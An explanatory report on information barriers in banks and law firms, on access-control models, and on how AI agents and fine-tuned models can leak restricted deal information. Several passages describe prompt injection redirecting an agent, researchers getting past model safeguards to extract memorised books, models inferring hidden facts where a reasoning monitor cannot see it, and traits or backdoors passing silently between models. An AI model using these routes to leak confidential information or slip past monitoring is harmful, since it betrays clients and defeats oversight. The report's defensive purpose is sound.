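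The SEC put much of the blame on poor coordination. The written procedures made the compliance officer's unit responsible for finding insider trading and didn't mention the other units, so each unit judged its own evidence separately. Poor coordination can only be part of the explanation, since the compliance officer had enough evidence without the other units and still closed the case.

Workload probably mattered too. This one officer was responsible for reviewing trades in over a million accounts, and by April 2013 at least 40 reviews were overdue, some by up to ten months. The procedures did not require the officer to check options, contracts that can multiply the profit from a tip, until July 2010. By then, the officer had conducted at least 65 reviews and obtained options data for only some. The firm never properly evaluated whether the procedures worked.

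The officer's log often gave no reason for closing a review beyond "no findings", so managers could hardly tell whether anyone was following the procedures. They learned of the Burger King review only in September 2012, after the SEC had charged Prado. That December the officer added a note to the log about takeover rumours and a 15% rise in the share price before the announcement. The firm gave investigators the altered log. It later paid a $5 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant.

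### Bankers' pressure on research analysts

In April 2003, ten large investment firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle with regulators. According to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003), regulators alleged that investment bankers had improper influence over the firms' research analysts from about mid-1999 to at least mid-2001. The bankers wanted favourable ratings for companies that paid them fees, while investors relied on the same ratings to choose shares. The firms neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

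Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup, told investors that its analysts were independent. According to the SEC's complaint, its bankers scored the analysts each year, and the banking revenue credited to an analyst was one of the most important factors in that analyst's bonus. The firm's head of research described its stock ratings as "ridiculous on face". In January 2001, none of the 1,179 ratings was "sell" and only one was "underperform".

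Jack Grubman, the firm's leading telecoms analyst, said in April 2001 that six companies needed lower ratings. Bankers pressed him not to downgrade them, and he kept advising investors to buy their shares. In the evaluations for 2000, the bankers had ranked Grubman first among the firm's analysts, and the brokers who served ordinary investors had ranked him last.

Pressure also came from senior management. Sanford Weill, co-chief executive of Citigroup and a director of AT&T, asked Grubman to take a "fresh look" at AT&T. Grubman raised its rating from neutral to buy in November 1999. A few months later, AT&T chose Salomon Smith Barney as a lead underwriter for a share offering that earned the firm $63 million. The complaint attributes the choice largely to Grubman's support.

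The bankers influenced what analysts published through the analysts' pay and through requests from senior people, so no secret document had to cross a wall. The settlement therefore dealt with money and authority as well as communication. It required the firms to separate the two departments physically, denied bankers any say over analysts' pay or the research budget, and barred analysts from sales pitches for banking business.

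Even under these terms, analysts at several of the settling firms later broke rules against soliciting banking business when their firms were competing to handle a share offering. Robert Cook uses this episode in *Time to Move On* to argue that the settlement had outlived its purpose. Cook is chief executive of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that regulates US brokers under the SEC's supervision. In December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the remaining terms (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025), and the court approved.

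FINRA's Rule 2241 still requires a barrier between research and banking, and it applies to more than 250 firms beyond those in the settlement. Unlike the settlement, it does not require a chaperone for every conversation between the two sides. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, criticised the change for this reason. Cook is defending FINRA's own rules, and the episode he cites shows that chaperones did not prevent every violation, but not how many they prevented.

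### Recurring causes and their counterparts in AI systems

The same few weaknesses recur across these cases, and each has a counterpart in a system of AI agents.

| Cause | Cases | Counterpart among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credentials | Virtu | Agents on both sides use one account or access key |
| People above the wall | Sidoti, Salomon Smith Barney | An orchestrator or human operator reads from one side and instructs the other |
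| Missing or unreliable logs | Virtu, Wells Fargo Advisors | Logs do not identify the agent, or an agent can edit them |
| Procedures never tested | Wells Fargo Advisors | Nobody rechecks the barrier after adding a tool or changing the model |
| Profit on the far side | Virtu, Sidoti, Salomon Smith Barney | Developers reward an agent for results that restricted information would improve |

Shared credentials are probably the easiest of these mistakes to repeat. A developer who sets up a deal agent and a trading agent may connect both to the bank's files through one service account (an account for software instead of a person). The file system then can't distinguish the agents, so it gives both the same access and records both under one name. The bank would be in Virtu's position, unable to say whether the trading agent had ever opened the deal folder.

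A human can fill the role of Sidoti's chief executive as easily as an orchestrator can. If a manager reads the deal agent's memo and then writes the trading agent's instructions, a control that inspects only the agents' messages and files will find nothing wrong, because nothing passed directly between them. A bank also recreates the problem if it runs a single agent that alternates between deal work and trading and keeps one set of notes for both.

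Software can record what agents do, but the record may still be useless, as the Wells Fargo log shows. The person whose work the log was supposed to document wrote it, gave few reasons in it, and could change it two years later. An agent's own summary of its work has similar weaknesses. A log that the harness writes automatically and the agent can't alter is better evidence, provided somebody examines it.

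Developers may use a score to train an agent or choose between versions of it, and that score can have the same effect as a bonus. If a trading agent is scored on profit, a version that exploits leaked deal information will look better than one that does not. The Salomon Smith Barney case suggests a less obvious risk, which is that an agent could become biased without ever seeing a deal document. If a bank's developers trained an agent that writes share research on ratings from the bank's deal team, it could learn to praise the bank's clients. Blocking its access to files would not help, because the influence comes through the ratings.

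The cases also support different conclusions about how much a supervisor should see. At Wells Fargo Advisors, someone needed to combine evidence from several units. A monitoring agent could do this for a million accounts without falling ten months behind. But to recognise suspicious trades before a deal is public, the agent would have to see both sides of the barrier, as the German banks' risk departments did. A leak from the agent could then be worse than the leaks it was meant to catch.

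### What regulators say about AI agents

FINRA added AI agents to its 2026 annual oversight report. The law firm Debevoise summarises the concerns in *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Agents may act beyond the authority their users meant to give them, their chains of actions may be hard to reconstruct, and they may mishandle sensitive data. The consultancy iason reports that FINRA advises firms to consider whether agents need extra controls, such as access restrictions, tracking of their actions and defined limits on what they may do.

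In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, who helps lead FINRA's work on generative AI, warns that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors or markets. The post lists kinds of agents that brokers are beginning to explore, including some that execute trades and some that watch for insider trading. It does not mention MNPI or information barriers by name, but it warns that agents may disclose or misuse sensitive or proprietary information, a category broad enough to include MNPI.

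FINRA has not created separate rules for AI agents. Its *Types of AI Agents* (2026) says that existing rules and securities laws still apply when firms use generative AI. A broker that uses AI to supervise its staff remains responsible for the quality of that supervision. FINRA suggests that the broker's policies may consider the model's "integrity, reliability and accuracy" (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025).

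Section 15(g) therefore still applies when a broker hands work to agents, and it may be easier to apply to them than insider trading law. The SEC would need to show only that the firm's procedures were inadequate for a business that uses agents, not what an agent knew or intended. If a broker gave its trading agent a login that also opened the deal folder, the SEC could bring much the same case as it brought against Virtu, without showing that the agent had looked inside. Whether the SEC would win is less certain, because the judge let the Section 15(g) claim against Virtu proceed but the parties settled before a trial could decide whether open access was enough.

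## Dividing the data and deciding which agent may read what

If a bank's trading agent has a login that also opens the deal folder, the barrier works only if the agent never looks inside. To avoid this, the bank has to decide in advance which agents may read or write each file. Two classic sets of rules cover this, one written for military computers and the other modelled on the Chinese walls of finance.

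### Bell–LaPadula: rules based on levels

The Bell–LaPadula model, which began with Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), gives every file and every running program a security level, such as Secret or Unclassified. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) sets out the model's two main rules. A program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's, and it may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's.

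Sandhu explains the ban on writing down with an example of three users. Tom lets Dick read a private file but doesn't want Harry to see it. Dick can copy the file and let Harry read the copy. This can happen without Dick's knowledge if Harry supplied Dick's text editor and programmed it to make the copy. If Dick is working at the Secret level and Harry is cleared only for Unclassified files, the ban prevents this, because the editor runs as a Secret program and can't put what it reads into an Unclassified file.

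Suppose the bank labels the deal agent and the deal folder Secret, and the trading agent and its files Unclassified. The trading agent can't open the deal folder, and the deal agent can't write to any file the trading agent can read. A hidden instruction in a contract might lead the deal agent to try to copy the offer price into a shared folder, but the file system would block the write.

The write rule applies to programs, not to people. A person with Secret clearance may write an Unclassified document, because the organisation trusts that person to leave the secrets out. An AI agent may do a trusted employee's job, but it is more like Dick's text editor, since anyone who can give it text to read may be able to redirect it. The bank should therefore apply the write rule to its agents.

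Levels alone don't suit a bank very well. The trading desk has its own secrets, such as customers' orders, and a deal agent at the Secret level could read all of them. Military systems solve this by adding categories to the labels. If the deal files carry the category "deal" and the desk's files carry "trading", an agent with only one category can't read the other side's files. The basic rules also let programs write to files at higher levels, so a trading agent at the Unclassified level could damage a deal file or plant an instruction in it. A stricter version lets programs write only at their own level.

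### Brewer–Nash: rules based on what the reader has read

A fixed label doesn't record what its holder has already seen. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) gives the example of a manager who needs one analyst to cover for another who is ill. The manager can't safely extend the substitute's access without knowing whether the substitute has already read a competitor's files.

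In Brewer and Nash's Chinese Wall model, all the files about one company form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict-of-interest class. A new analyst may start with any company. After reading about one oil company, the analyst may read about any bank, but not about another oil company.

A user may read a file *o* only if every file they have already read is either in the same dataset as *o* or in a different conflict class. They may write to *o* only if the read rule allows access to it and every confidential file they have read is in the same dataset as *o*. Sanitised data, which is disguised so that nobody can tell which company it describes, doesn't count as confidential.

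We can apply these rules to the two-agent bank by putting the deal folder and the trading desk's files in one conflict class, because no agent should read both. If the bank also has a file on a company that supplies the target, that file belongs to a different class, so both agents may read it.

| Step | Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deal agent reads the deal folder | Allowed | It has read nothing yet |
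| 2 | Deal agent writes a memo in the deal folder | Allowed | It has read only that folder |
| 3 | Deal agent reads the supplier file | Allowed | Different conflict class |
| 4 | Deal agent writes a note about the bid in the supplier file | Refused | It has read the deal folder |
| 5 | Deal agent writes another memo in the deal folder | Refused | It has read the supplier file |
| 6 | Trading agent reads the desk's files | Allowed | It has read nothing yet |
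| 7 | Trading agent reads the deal folder | Refused | Same conflict class as the desk's files |
| 8 | Trading agent reads the supplier file | Allowed | Different conflict class |

Without the write rule, the deal agent's note would go into the supplier file at step 4, and the trading agent would learn of the bid at step 8, even though neither agent had broken the read rule.

In a test case from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to read an overview that business partners may see, then read a confidential quarterly report, and then send a partner a combined summary. The agent is allowed to read both documents, and neither document contains a rule against combining them for this recipient. A rule based on what the agent has read would block the message even though the model doesn't know the policy.

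Step 5 shows a drawback of the write rule: reading a second dataset silently removes the right to write to the first, as Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues (2024) point out in *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*. They tightened some definitions and then checked all the model's theorems with proof software, so the problem is not a flaw in the proofs. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, considered the restriction unacceptable because a consultant who took on a second client could no longer write anything into the system.

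Sandhu proposed applying the write rule to each running program instead of each person. A consultant who advises a bank and an oil company would open a separate session for each, and each session could read and write only that client's files. Other designers have dropped the original write rule, and Capozucca and colleagues mention a Chinese wall system for Unix that uses its own mechanism for writing. Buyers of software that promises such walls should therefore try step 4 on it.

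The read rule still has to apply to each person. Brewer and Nash warned that if the system tracked each program separately, a user could read two competitors' files by opening them in different programs. A banker could do the same by starting a new agent for each competitor and reading both summaries. The bank therefore needs a reading history for each person as well as each agent. An agent that loads notes from earlier tasks must also keep its reading history from those tasks, even if its context window is empty.

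Conflicts don't always fall into neat classes. An energy group may compete with both an oil company and a wind farm operator, even though those two don't compete with each other. Capozucca and colleagues credit the computer scientist Lin with the now standard solution of listing the pairs that conflict.

### What changes when the reader is an agent

Within the outer limits set by the two models, security engineers try to follow the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder stated in 1975. Under this principle, a program should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted in *SkillScope*, 2026). Organisations rarely achieve this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions.

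Excess permissions last because their holders seldom use them. A banker who moved from trading to deals two years ago may still have access to the old trading folders but have forgotten about them. If the banker's agent inherits that access, a search for the target's name will find those folders immediately. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), which describes Google's plans for access control, lists this inheritance among the new risks that agents bring. Microsoft's Copilot assistant had a similar problem when it launched. In *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, Redmond (2026) recalls a "staggering" lack of guardrails as Copilot accessed files across SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system.

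If an agent serves people on both sides of a barrier and works under its own account, that account needs access to everything any of its users may see. A trader could then ask for the deal team's valuation and get it, because the file system checks only the agent's account. The software therefore has to check the permissions of the person asking every time the agent reads something. If the agent answers in a group chat, it should use only what everyone in the group may see.

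A shared search index makes mistakes in permissions easier to exploit. The index holds text from both sides of the barrier, so the search software has to remove forbidden results before the model reads them. Removing them from the finished answer is too late, because they may already have influenced the rest of it. The permissions on the files must also be right. In another case from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, a user asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a colleague. The personnel department has temporarily left a pay and staffing plan there under a harmless title, and the model shares it along with the other files. The restriction on the plan should have stayed with it when somebody moved it to that folder.

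Agents choose their own route to a goal, and this is the hardest change to plan for. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that can prepare a report in two ways. It can analyse a few approved records locally, or retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside service. The outside service may be essential to the second plan, so granting only the access that plan needs would still expose far more data than the task requires.

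Zhou and Zhang therefore want the system to compare plans before it grants any more access. If G is the set of permissions already granted and A(π) is the set that plan π needs, the system should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies A(π) ⊆ G. It should ask for more access only if it finds none. For example, a trading agent could estimate the target's value from the company's published accounts instead of searching the whole bank for valuations.

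Current agents can't be relied on to limit themselves to the privileges they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool was enough but one with more privileges was also available. Six of the agents picked the tool with more privileges in more than 30% of cases.

### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to give each compartment its own agent, which is Sandhu's solution applied to AI. The deal agent's account can open only the deal files, and the trading agent's account can open only the desk's files. Ordinary file permissions can enforce this separation, and an auditor can check it without understanding the model.

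Separation used to be expensive because it required more staff. Brewer and Nash prove that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class, meaning its largest group of competing companies. A bank that covers five carmakers therefore needs at least five analysts. Adding a fifth AI agent costs very little, although the people who read the agents' work still have to be kept apart. Separation doesn't help with a job that needs information from both sides of the barrier, such as controlling the bank's total risk.

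Another remedy is to grant permissions for one task at a time. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could reset an employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out which permissions the task needs when somebody assigns it. The paper concludes that this is feasible but not yet ready for deployment. It also argues that the protection should last as agents become more capable, because an agent can't misuse a credential it was never given. This holds only if the agent has no other route to the data, such as an old password in a file it can read.

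Task permissions have to specify more than which tools an agent may use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says the limits should also cover whether the current step needs the tool, which file or recipient the agent names, how much data comes back, and what the agent may pass to a helper. A deal agent might be allowed to use email, but only to write to the deal team. The paper warns that tasks can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may request more access than the user intended. It also recommends counting false refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. If refusals are too frequent, staff will probably ask for broader permissions and get them.

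Per-task permissions alone don't create an information barrier. An agent that keeps notes could read the deal folder on Monday and use what it learned while working with the desk's files on Tuesday, even if it had no more access than it needed on either day. The system that grants permissions must therefore check what the agent has already read, as Brewer and Nash required.

The bank can also keep passwords and access keys away from the agent. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a system in which a separate program, the custodian, holds the credentials. The user approves a precise description of an operation, and the custodian carries out only that operation. A hijacked agent can't send a key to an outsider or reuse it later, because it never had one. If every request goes through the custodian under the agent's own name, the bank also avoids the problem Virtu had with shared logins.

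A custodian protects the key, not the data, so it will let the trading agent read the deal folder if the bank has told it to. Restrictions can also be lost before they reach the service that must enforce them. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, but the system turns this into a general permission to send email. The mail service can then check the credential correctly and still let the agent send the summary to Bob.

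A bank should probably start with separate agents, since that barrier depends least on interpreting the task correctly. Task permissions and a custodian can then limit the damage each agent can do within its own compartment. None of these measures can take back what an agent has already read, so the bank also needs information-flow control.

Valente and Zalewski would go further and judge each action by its context. In their hypothetical example, an agent called SalesGenie is allowed to read sales reports but tries to open a secret strategy document. Google's older system checks the user, the device and the application, and lets the request through. Their proposed system would also consider that the user works only on financial services accounts in one region and has recently tried to open unrelated files. This could catch routes to restricted information that nobody foresaw, but the decision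 would rest partly on an AI system's judgement. The design therefore keeps a minimum set of fixed rules underneath, and a barrier around a secret bid should rely mainly on those rules.

### The Copilot fault of January 2026

Even a simple rule fails if the software doesn't apply it everywhere. Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Companies can label items Confidential and set a data loss prevention policy to keep Copilot from using them. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot was using confidential emails anyway, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). In a 3 February advisory, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and by 10 February it was rolling out a fix.

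*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Copilot summarised the emails as well as retrieving them. Microsoft replied that the fault had not given anyone access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". This is plausible, because Microsoft told ITPro that the user had written the affected emails (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*).

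But the policy was meant to restrict Copilot, not the user. A banker may be entitled to read an email about a bid that the bank has decided no AI tool should process. If Copilot includes the email in a summary, the banker may paste the summary into a document for a wider audience without noticing where the information came from. The barrier between the confidential emails and Copilot failed, although there are no reports that anyone saw information they weren't entitled to see.

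Microsoft partly conceded this in a statement to the BBC, carried by GMX, which said that Copilot had not behaved as intended but that Microsoft's access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact". The policies may have stayed switched on, but Copilot did not apply them in two of the most obvious places to look for confidential email. A company could have found the fault by sending itself a labelled message and asking Copilot about it.

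Microsoft 365 for IT Pros ran this test after the fix, with an email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot answered that it could find an internal reference to the project but couldn't disclose the content. That answer is harmless when the user wrote the email, but if a search tool gave a trading agent the same answer about the target, it would confirm that the bank had a secret.

A working policy has other gaps. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) explains that a Confidential label doesn't block Copilot unless the label's usage rights or a separate rule do. Citations, file titles and files that users upload with a question can still leak information. *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* (Redmond, 2026) reports long delays before some new Copilot rules took effect. A company should therefore test a new rule before relying on it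 to protect secrets.

### Client walls in law firms

Law firms face much the same problem as banks, because one firm may act for competitors or hire a lawyer who used to represent the other side. They use barriers called ethical walls to keep one client's information from lawyers who work for another. If a wall fails, a court can bar the whole firm from a case. Most public information about adapting these walls to agents comes from companies that sell the software.

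*Agents and Ethical Walls* (Pereyra, 2026) sets out the view of Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms. Existing walls control which people can open which documents. Pereyra argues that agents strain this arrangement because they decide for themselves what to read, carry information from one client's case to another, and read too much for a supervising lawyer to check. An agent might review hundreds of documents in minutes, and one of them might be misfiled or concern a different client with a similar name.

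Harvey proposes confining each agent to a single matter, the legal term for one piece of work for a client. The AI platform would copy the firm's walls from the systems the firm already uses to check conflicts and store documents. It would also log every document an agent opens, so that the firm could show a court that the agent had not breached the wall. Pereyra says that Harvey's product enforces walls on retrieval, context and output, but gives no test results.

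iManage's *Are Your Information Barriers AI-Ready?* is more open about what is missing. iManage sells the document systems that many law firms use, and it says that most agents today inherit the access of whoever starts them. It also says that many organisations leave most of their documents open to all staff and lock only the most sensitive. In such a firm, an agent that respects every existing permission can still read nearly everything. Copying the firm's walls into an AI platform, as Harvey recommends, wouldn't change that.

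iManage also describes a route around the walls. Some AI tools let a lawyer upload protected documents to a shared workspace, or vault, and invite colleagues to it. The vault doesn't check whether those colleagues are on the right side of the wall. iManage says it is working with AI suppliers on this, but that the work is at an early stage. Its customers also want to keep AI away from certain matters altogether, such as child protection cases, and its product can't yet do this. These admissions are more credible than the companies' claims for their products, because they don't help iManage sell anything today.

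Harvey and iManage both want firms to automate their walls, but an automated wall needs a set rule for unclear cases that a lawyer could judge one by one. Pereyra says that document systems often grant access when permission is unclear and log it for later review. Harvey wants agents to skip any document they can't confirm belongs to the matter and flag the uncertainty. This is the safer default for a wall, but it could cause a review of a company's contracts to miss an important one. The flag should go to the staff who manage the walls, because if it names the skipped document, it may reveal the other client's business to the lawyer on the case.

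## Keeping restricted information out of a model's weights

File permissions control who can open a file, but they don't protect its contents once the bank has trained a model on it. Suppose the bank fine-tunes a finished model, that is, trains it further, on a smaller set of internal documents that includes the deal folder. The trading agent still can't open the folder, but it uses the same weights as every other user of the model, and the folder helped set those weights. No part of the weights belongs to the deal folder alone, so the bank can't remove the folder's influence for the trading agent and keep it for the deal agent.

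Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, write that this kind of training "effectively flattens internal data silos". They work at Microsoft, which sells a service for fine-tuning models on company documents. They point out that filtering the model's answers can't restore the silos. A filter may detect a card number, but it can't determine whether an answer about pay policy came from a document the user isn't allowed to read. The answer may also paraphrase the document, so the filter has no matching text to detect.

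### What a model memorises

The standard test for memorisation is to give a model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. A match may only mean that the passage was easy to predict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore ran the test on 5,000 Wikipedia passages a model had seen in training and 5,000 newer ones it had not. When the model had to supply only the next 10 tokens, it got 7.5% of the old passages right and about 1.8% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was good guessing. When it had to supply 50, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a long match is much better evidence of memorisation.

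A model can also store a passage without being likely to produce it. If it produces a passage with probability p on each try, the chance that the passage appears at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A passage with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost never appear in a single answer, but has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 30,000 tries. Using this formula, Cooper and colleagues found evidence that the open model Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 tries.

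For a bank, the larger figure may matter more. Somebody who wants the text of a contract has to get the model to write it out, but somebody who wants the name of a takeover target already has a list of possible answers and only needs to find the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. A trader who can see the model's probabilities could compare all 500 listed companies this way, even if the model never outputs a name.

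The best evidence on what causes memorisation comes from Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*. They trained pairs of models on the same text, except that one of each pair also received book passages, invented biographies and other insertions, repeated up to 256 times. Memorisation rose with repetition and fell when the rest of the training text was larger. The larger models (8 billion weights instead of 1 billion) needed fewer repeats to memorise an insertion. Models that received the insertions only in the first quarter of training had not retained them by the end. Those that received them only in the last quarter memorised more than usual.

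Wei and colleagues found that an 8-billion-weight model could still supply personal details after training on many different paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. When each biography appeared many times, this model was better at supplying the details from a name alone than the model that had seen exact copies. Dozens of emails and memos about a takeover likewise describe one deal in different words, so removing duplicate files before training would leave nearly all of them in place.

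Fine-tuning favours memorisation because the model sees the bank's documents last, the collection is small, and the model usually goes through it several times. According to the survey *Beyond Data Privacy* by Du, Li and colleagues (2025), attacks that try to tell whether a given text was in a model's original training data do no better than guessing under rigorous conditions, but they are far more effective against fine-tuned models.

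Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, tracked memorisation during fine-tuning. Developers usually stop training when the model no longer improves on documents it hasn't seen. When the researchers continued past that point, memorisation kept rising until training had lasted about ten times as long. Stopping at the usual point prevented much of this memorisation, but helped least with rare details that can't be predicted from the rest of the text, such as which company a code name refers to. An average score for the whole collection could easily miss memorisation of such a detail, because averages can hide leaks concentrated in single records (*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, 2026).

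### Whole books from commercial models

Commercial models come with safeguards against reproducing their training data, but these limit what a model says and leave the stored text where it is. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. They supplied a sentence or so from the beginning of each book and counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

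| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

Gemini and Grok continued the book on request, but the researchers had to get past the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. Each figure comes from a single run with settings chosen for that model, so the table can't be used to rank the models by risk. The table also shows an unusually successful case. Across the thirteen books the researchers tried, most runs recovered 10% or less, although Claude produced more than 94% of each of four books. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and recovered nothing.

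GPT-4.1's low figure reflects its refusals more than its memory. It declined to continue past the end of the first chapter, so the test didn't show how much of the rest it had stored. Similarly, if the trading agent declines to discuss the target, the bank learns little about what is in the weights. Changing the model may also change what it declines to do. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that GPT-4o reproduced long excerpts from books after fine-tuning, whereas the original version had only retold the plot. However, a detailed critique, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), rejects that paper's headline claims because of how it elicited and measured memorisation.

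Famous books are a poor guide to how much of a bank's files a model would store. Copies and quotations of *Harry Potter* are all over the internet, whereas a deal memo may appear in the training data once. All four models also now have successors. Still, the study shows that a model can store hundreds of pages almost intact, and that a company can put such a model on sale.

### Working out what the documents leave out

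Banks give secret deals code names, and a bank could try to make deal documents safe for training by replacing every company's name with one. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested a very similar substitution with cities. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements about unnamed cities, for example that "City 50337" is 16,900 km from Sydney. They never stated in the training documents that City 50337 was Paris. They hid five cities this way and gave about 5,000 distances and directions between each one and known cities. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so that the model couldn't simply pick a close neighbour.

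The researchers then asked the model what country City 50337 was in and what people ate there. It answered correctly more often than chance would explain, both in its own words and in multiple-choice tests, without writing out any reasoning. It had apparently inferred the city's identity during training. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it was given up to 200 of the statements in its context window and allowed no written reasoning. An overseer who reads an agent's reasoning for signs of a leak could therefore find none, because the agent would already have the answer when it started work.

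The ability was unreliable. In another of the paper's five tasks, the models had to identify mathematical functions from examples of their results, and they never learned some of the functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, so an older model's failure is only weak evidence that a newer one will fail.

Later work has found the effect in some cases but not others. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city task with Google's Gemma 3 12B. When they fine-tuned all the model's layers, it almost never identified the city. It did somewhat better when they changed only one layer. They also found that successful fine-tuning often amounted to adding one fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state, which pushed it towards a concept it already had. If this explanation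 is right, a model is likely to identify a listed company behind a code name, because it already knows the company from public sources and only has to connect it with the code name.

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model can connect facts stored in its weights to new observations. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots and then showed it examples of each one's replies. It could name the chatbot that always answers in German, but it mostly failed to name the one that gives wrong yes-or-no answers and the one that prefers words beginning with a vowel. The trading agent would be in a similar position if it had deal facts in its weights and watched the market for events that fit them.

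A model that usually guesses wrong is still a problem for an information barrier, because the desk can profit from one correct guess about a bid and may lose little on wrong ones. Removing names makes documents safer to train on, but the bank should continue to treat a model trained on them as part of the deal compartment.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. The bank might use the deal agent's model to write practice material for the trading agent, and have somebody remove every reference to deals. Even then, some influence could survive. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on data unrelated to the trait.

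Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that a student model trained on the lists chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether this also happens with ordinary prose whose meaning is fixed in advance. They told copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a certain animal and then to paraphrase sentences about subjects such as microscopes. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. They then trained fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. For comparison, they trained other copies on paraphrases from a model that had not been told to love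 an animal.

Students whose teacher preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the comparison group. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 4 for elephants, wolves and owls, though the result for owls could have been chance. The preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points when the teacher paraphrased sentences that called dolphins vicious bullies, and a reviewer who read every sentence would have found nothing to remove.

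The effect appears mostly between copies of the same model, which is its main limit. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between two openly available models, OLMo and Qwen, and concluded that it transferred in neither direction. The largest rise in the six tests was from 11.9% to 13.2%. Gisler and colleagues mention one report of transfer between different models, but the text in that study still contained hints of the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises a finding that may explain this limit. Transfer depends on rare points in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different words, and hiding those points from the student mostly removes the effect.

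An animal preference is much less specific than the name of a takeover target. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that students could learn to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which they could not have known from anywhere else. They also picked up a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) and a tendency to hack in an agent task. The effect depended heavily on the exact set-up. None of these studies showed a specific business secret being passed on, but the random network result suggests that students can pick up more detailed information than a general preference.

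A model can pick up a trait from another model's scores, as well as from its text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had one model judge another's answers during training, and the judge's preference passed to the model it scored. They detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model. A bank that lets the deal agent's model grade the trading agent could therefore repeat Salomon Smith Barney's mistake of letting bankers score analysts.

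As an easy precaution, the bank should treat anything a deal model produces, including numbers and grades, as deal material and keep it out of the trading model's training. If the bank has to train on this output, it should at least build the two agents on different base models.

### A separate model for each compartment

Bhatt and colleagues propose that users should be allowed to use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document in its training data. Users then can't learn anything from the model that they weren't already allowed to read, however much it memorised or inferred. For an information barrier, the trading agent counts as a user, so its model could be trained only on documents the agent may read.

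The drawback is that a model trained on broad data has few permitted users. Suppose the bank has five secret deals, each with its own team of six, and one department head cleared for all of them. Only the department head may use a model trained on all five sets of files. Five separate models can serve all 31 people, but each is trained on only one deal's files. The bank could also train one model only on material that everybody may read, but this may leave out most of what would make the model useful.

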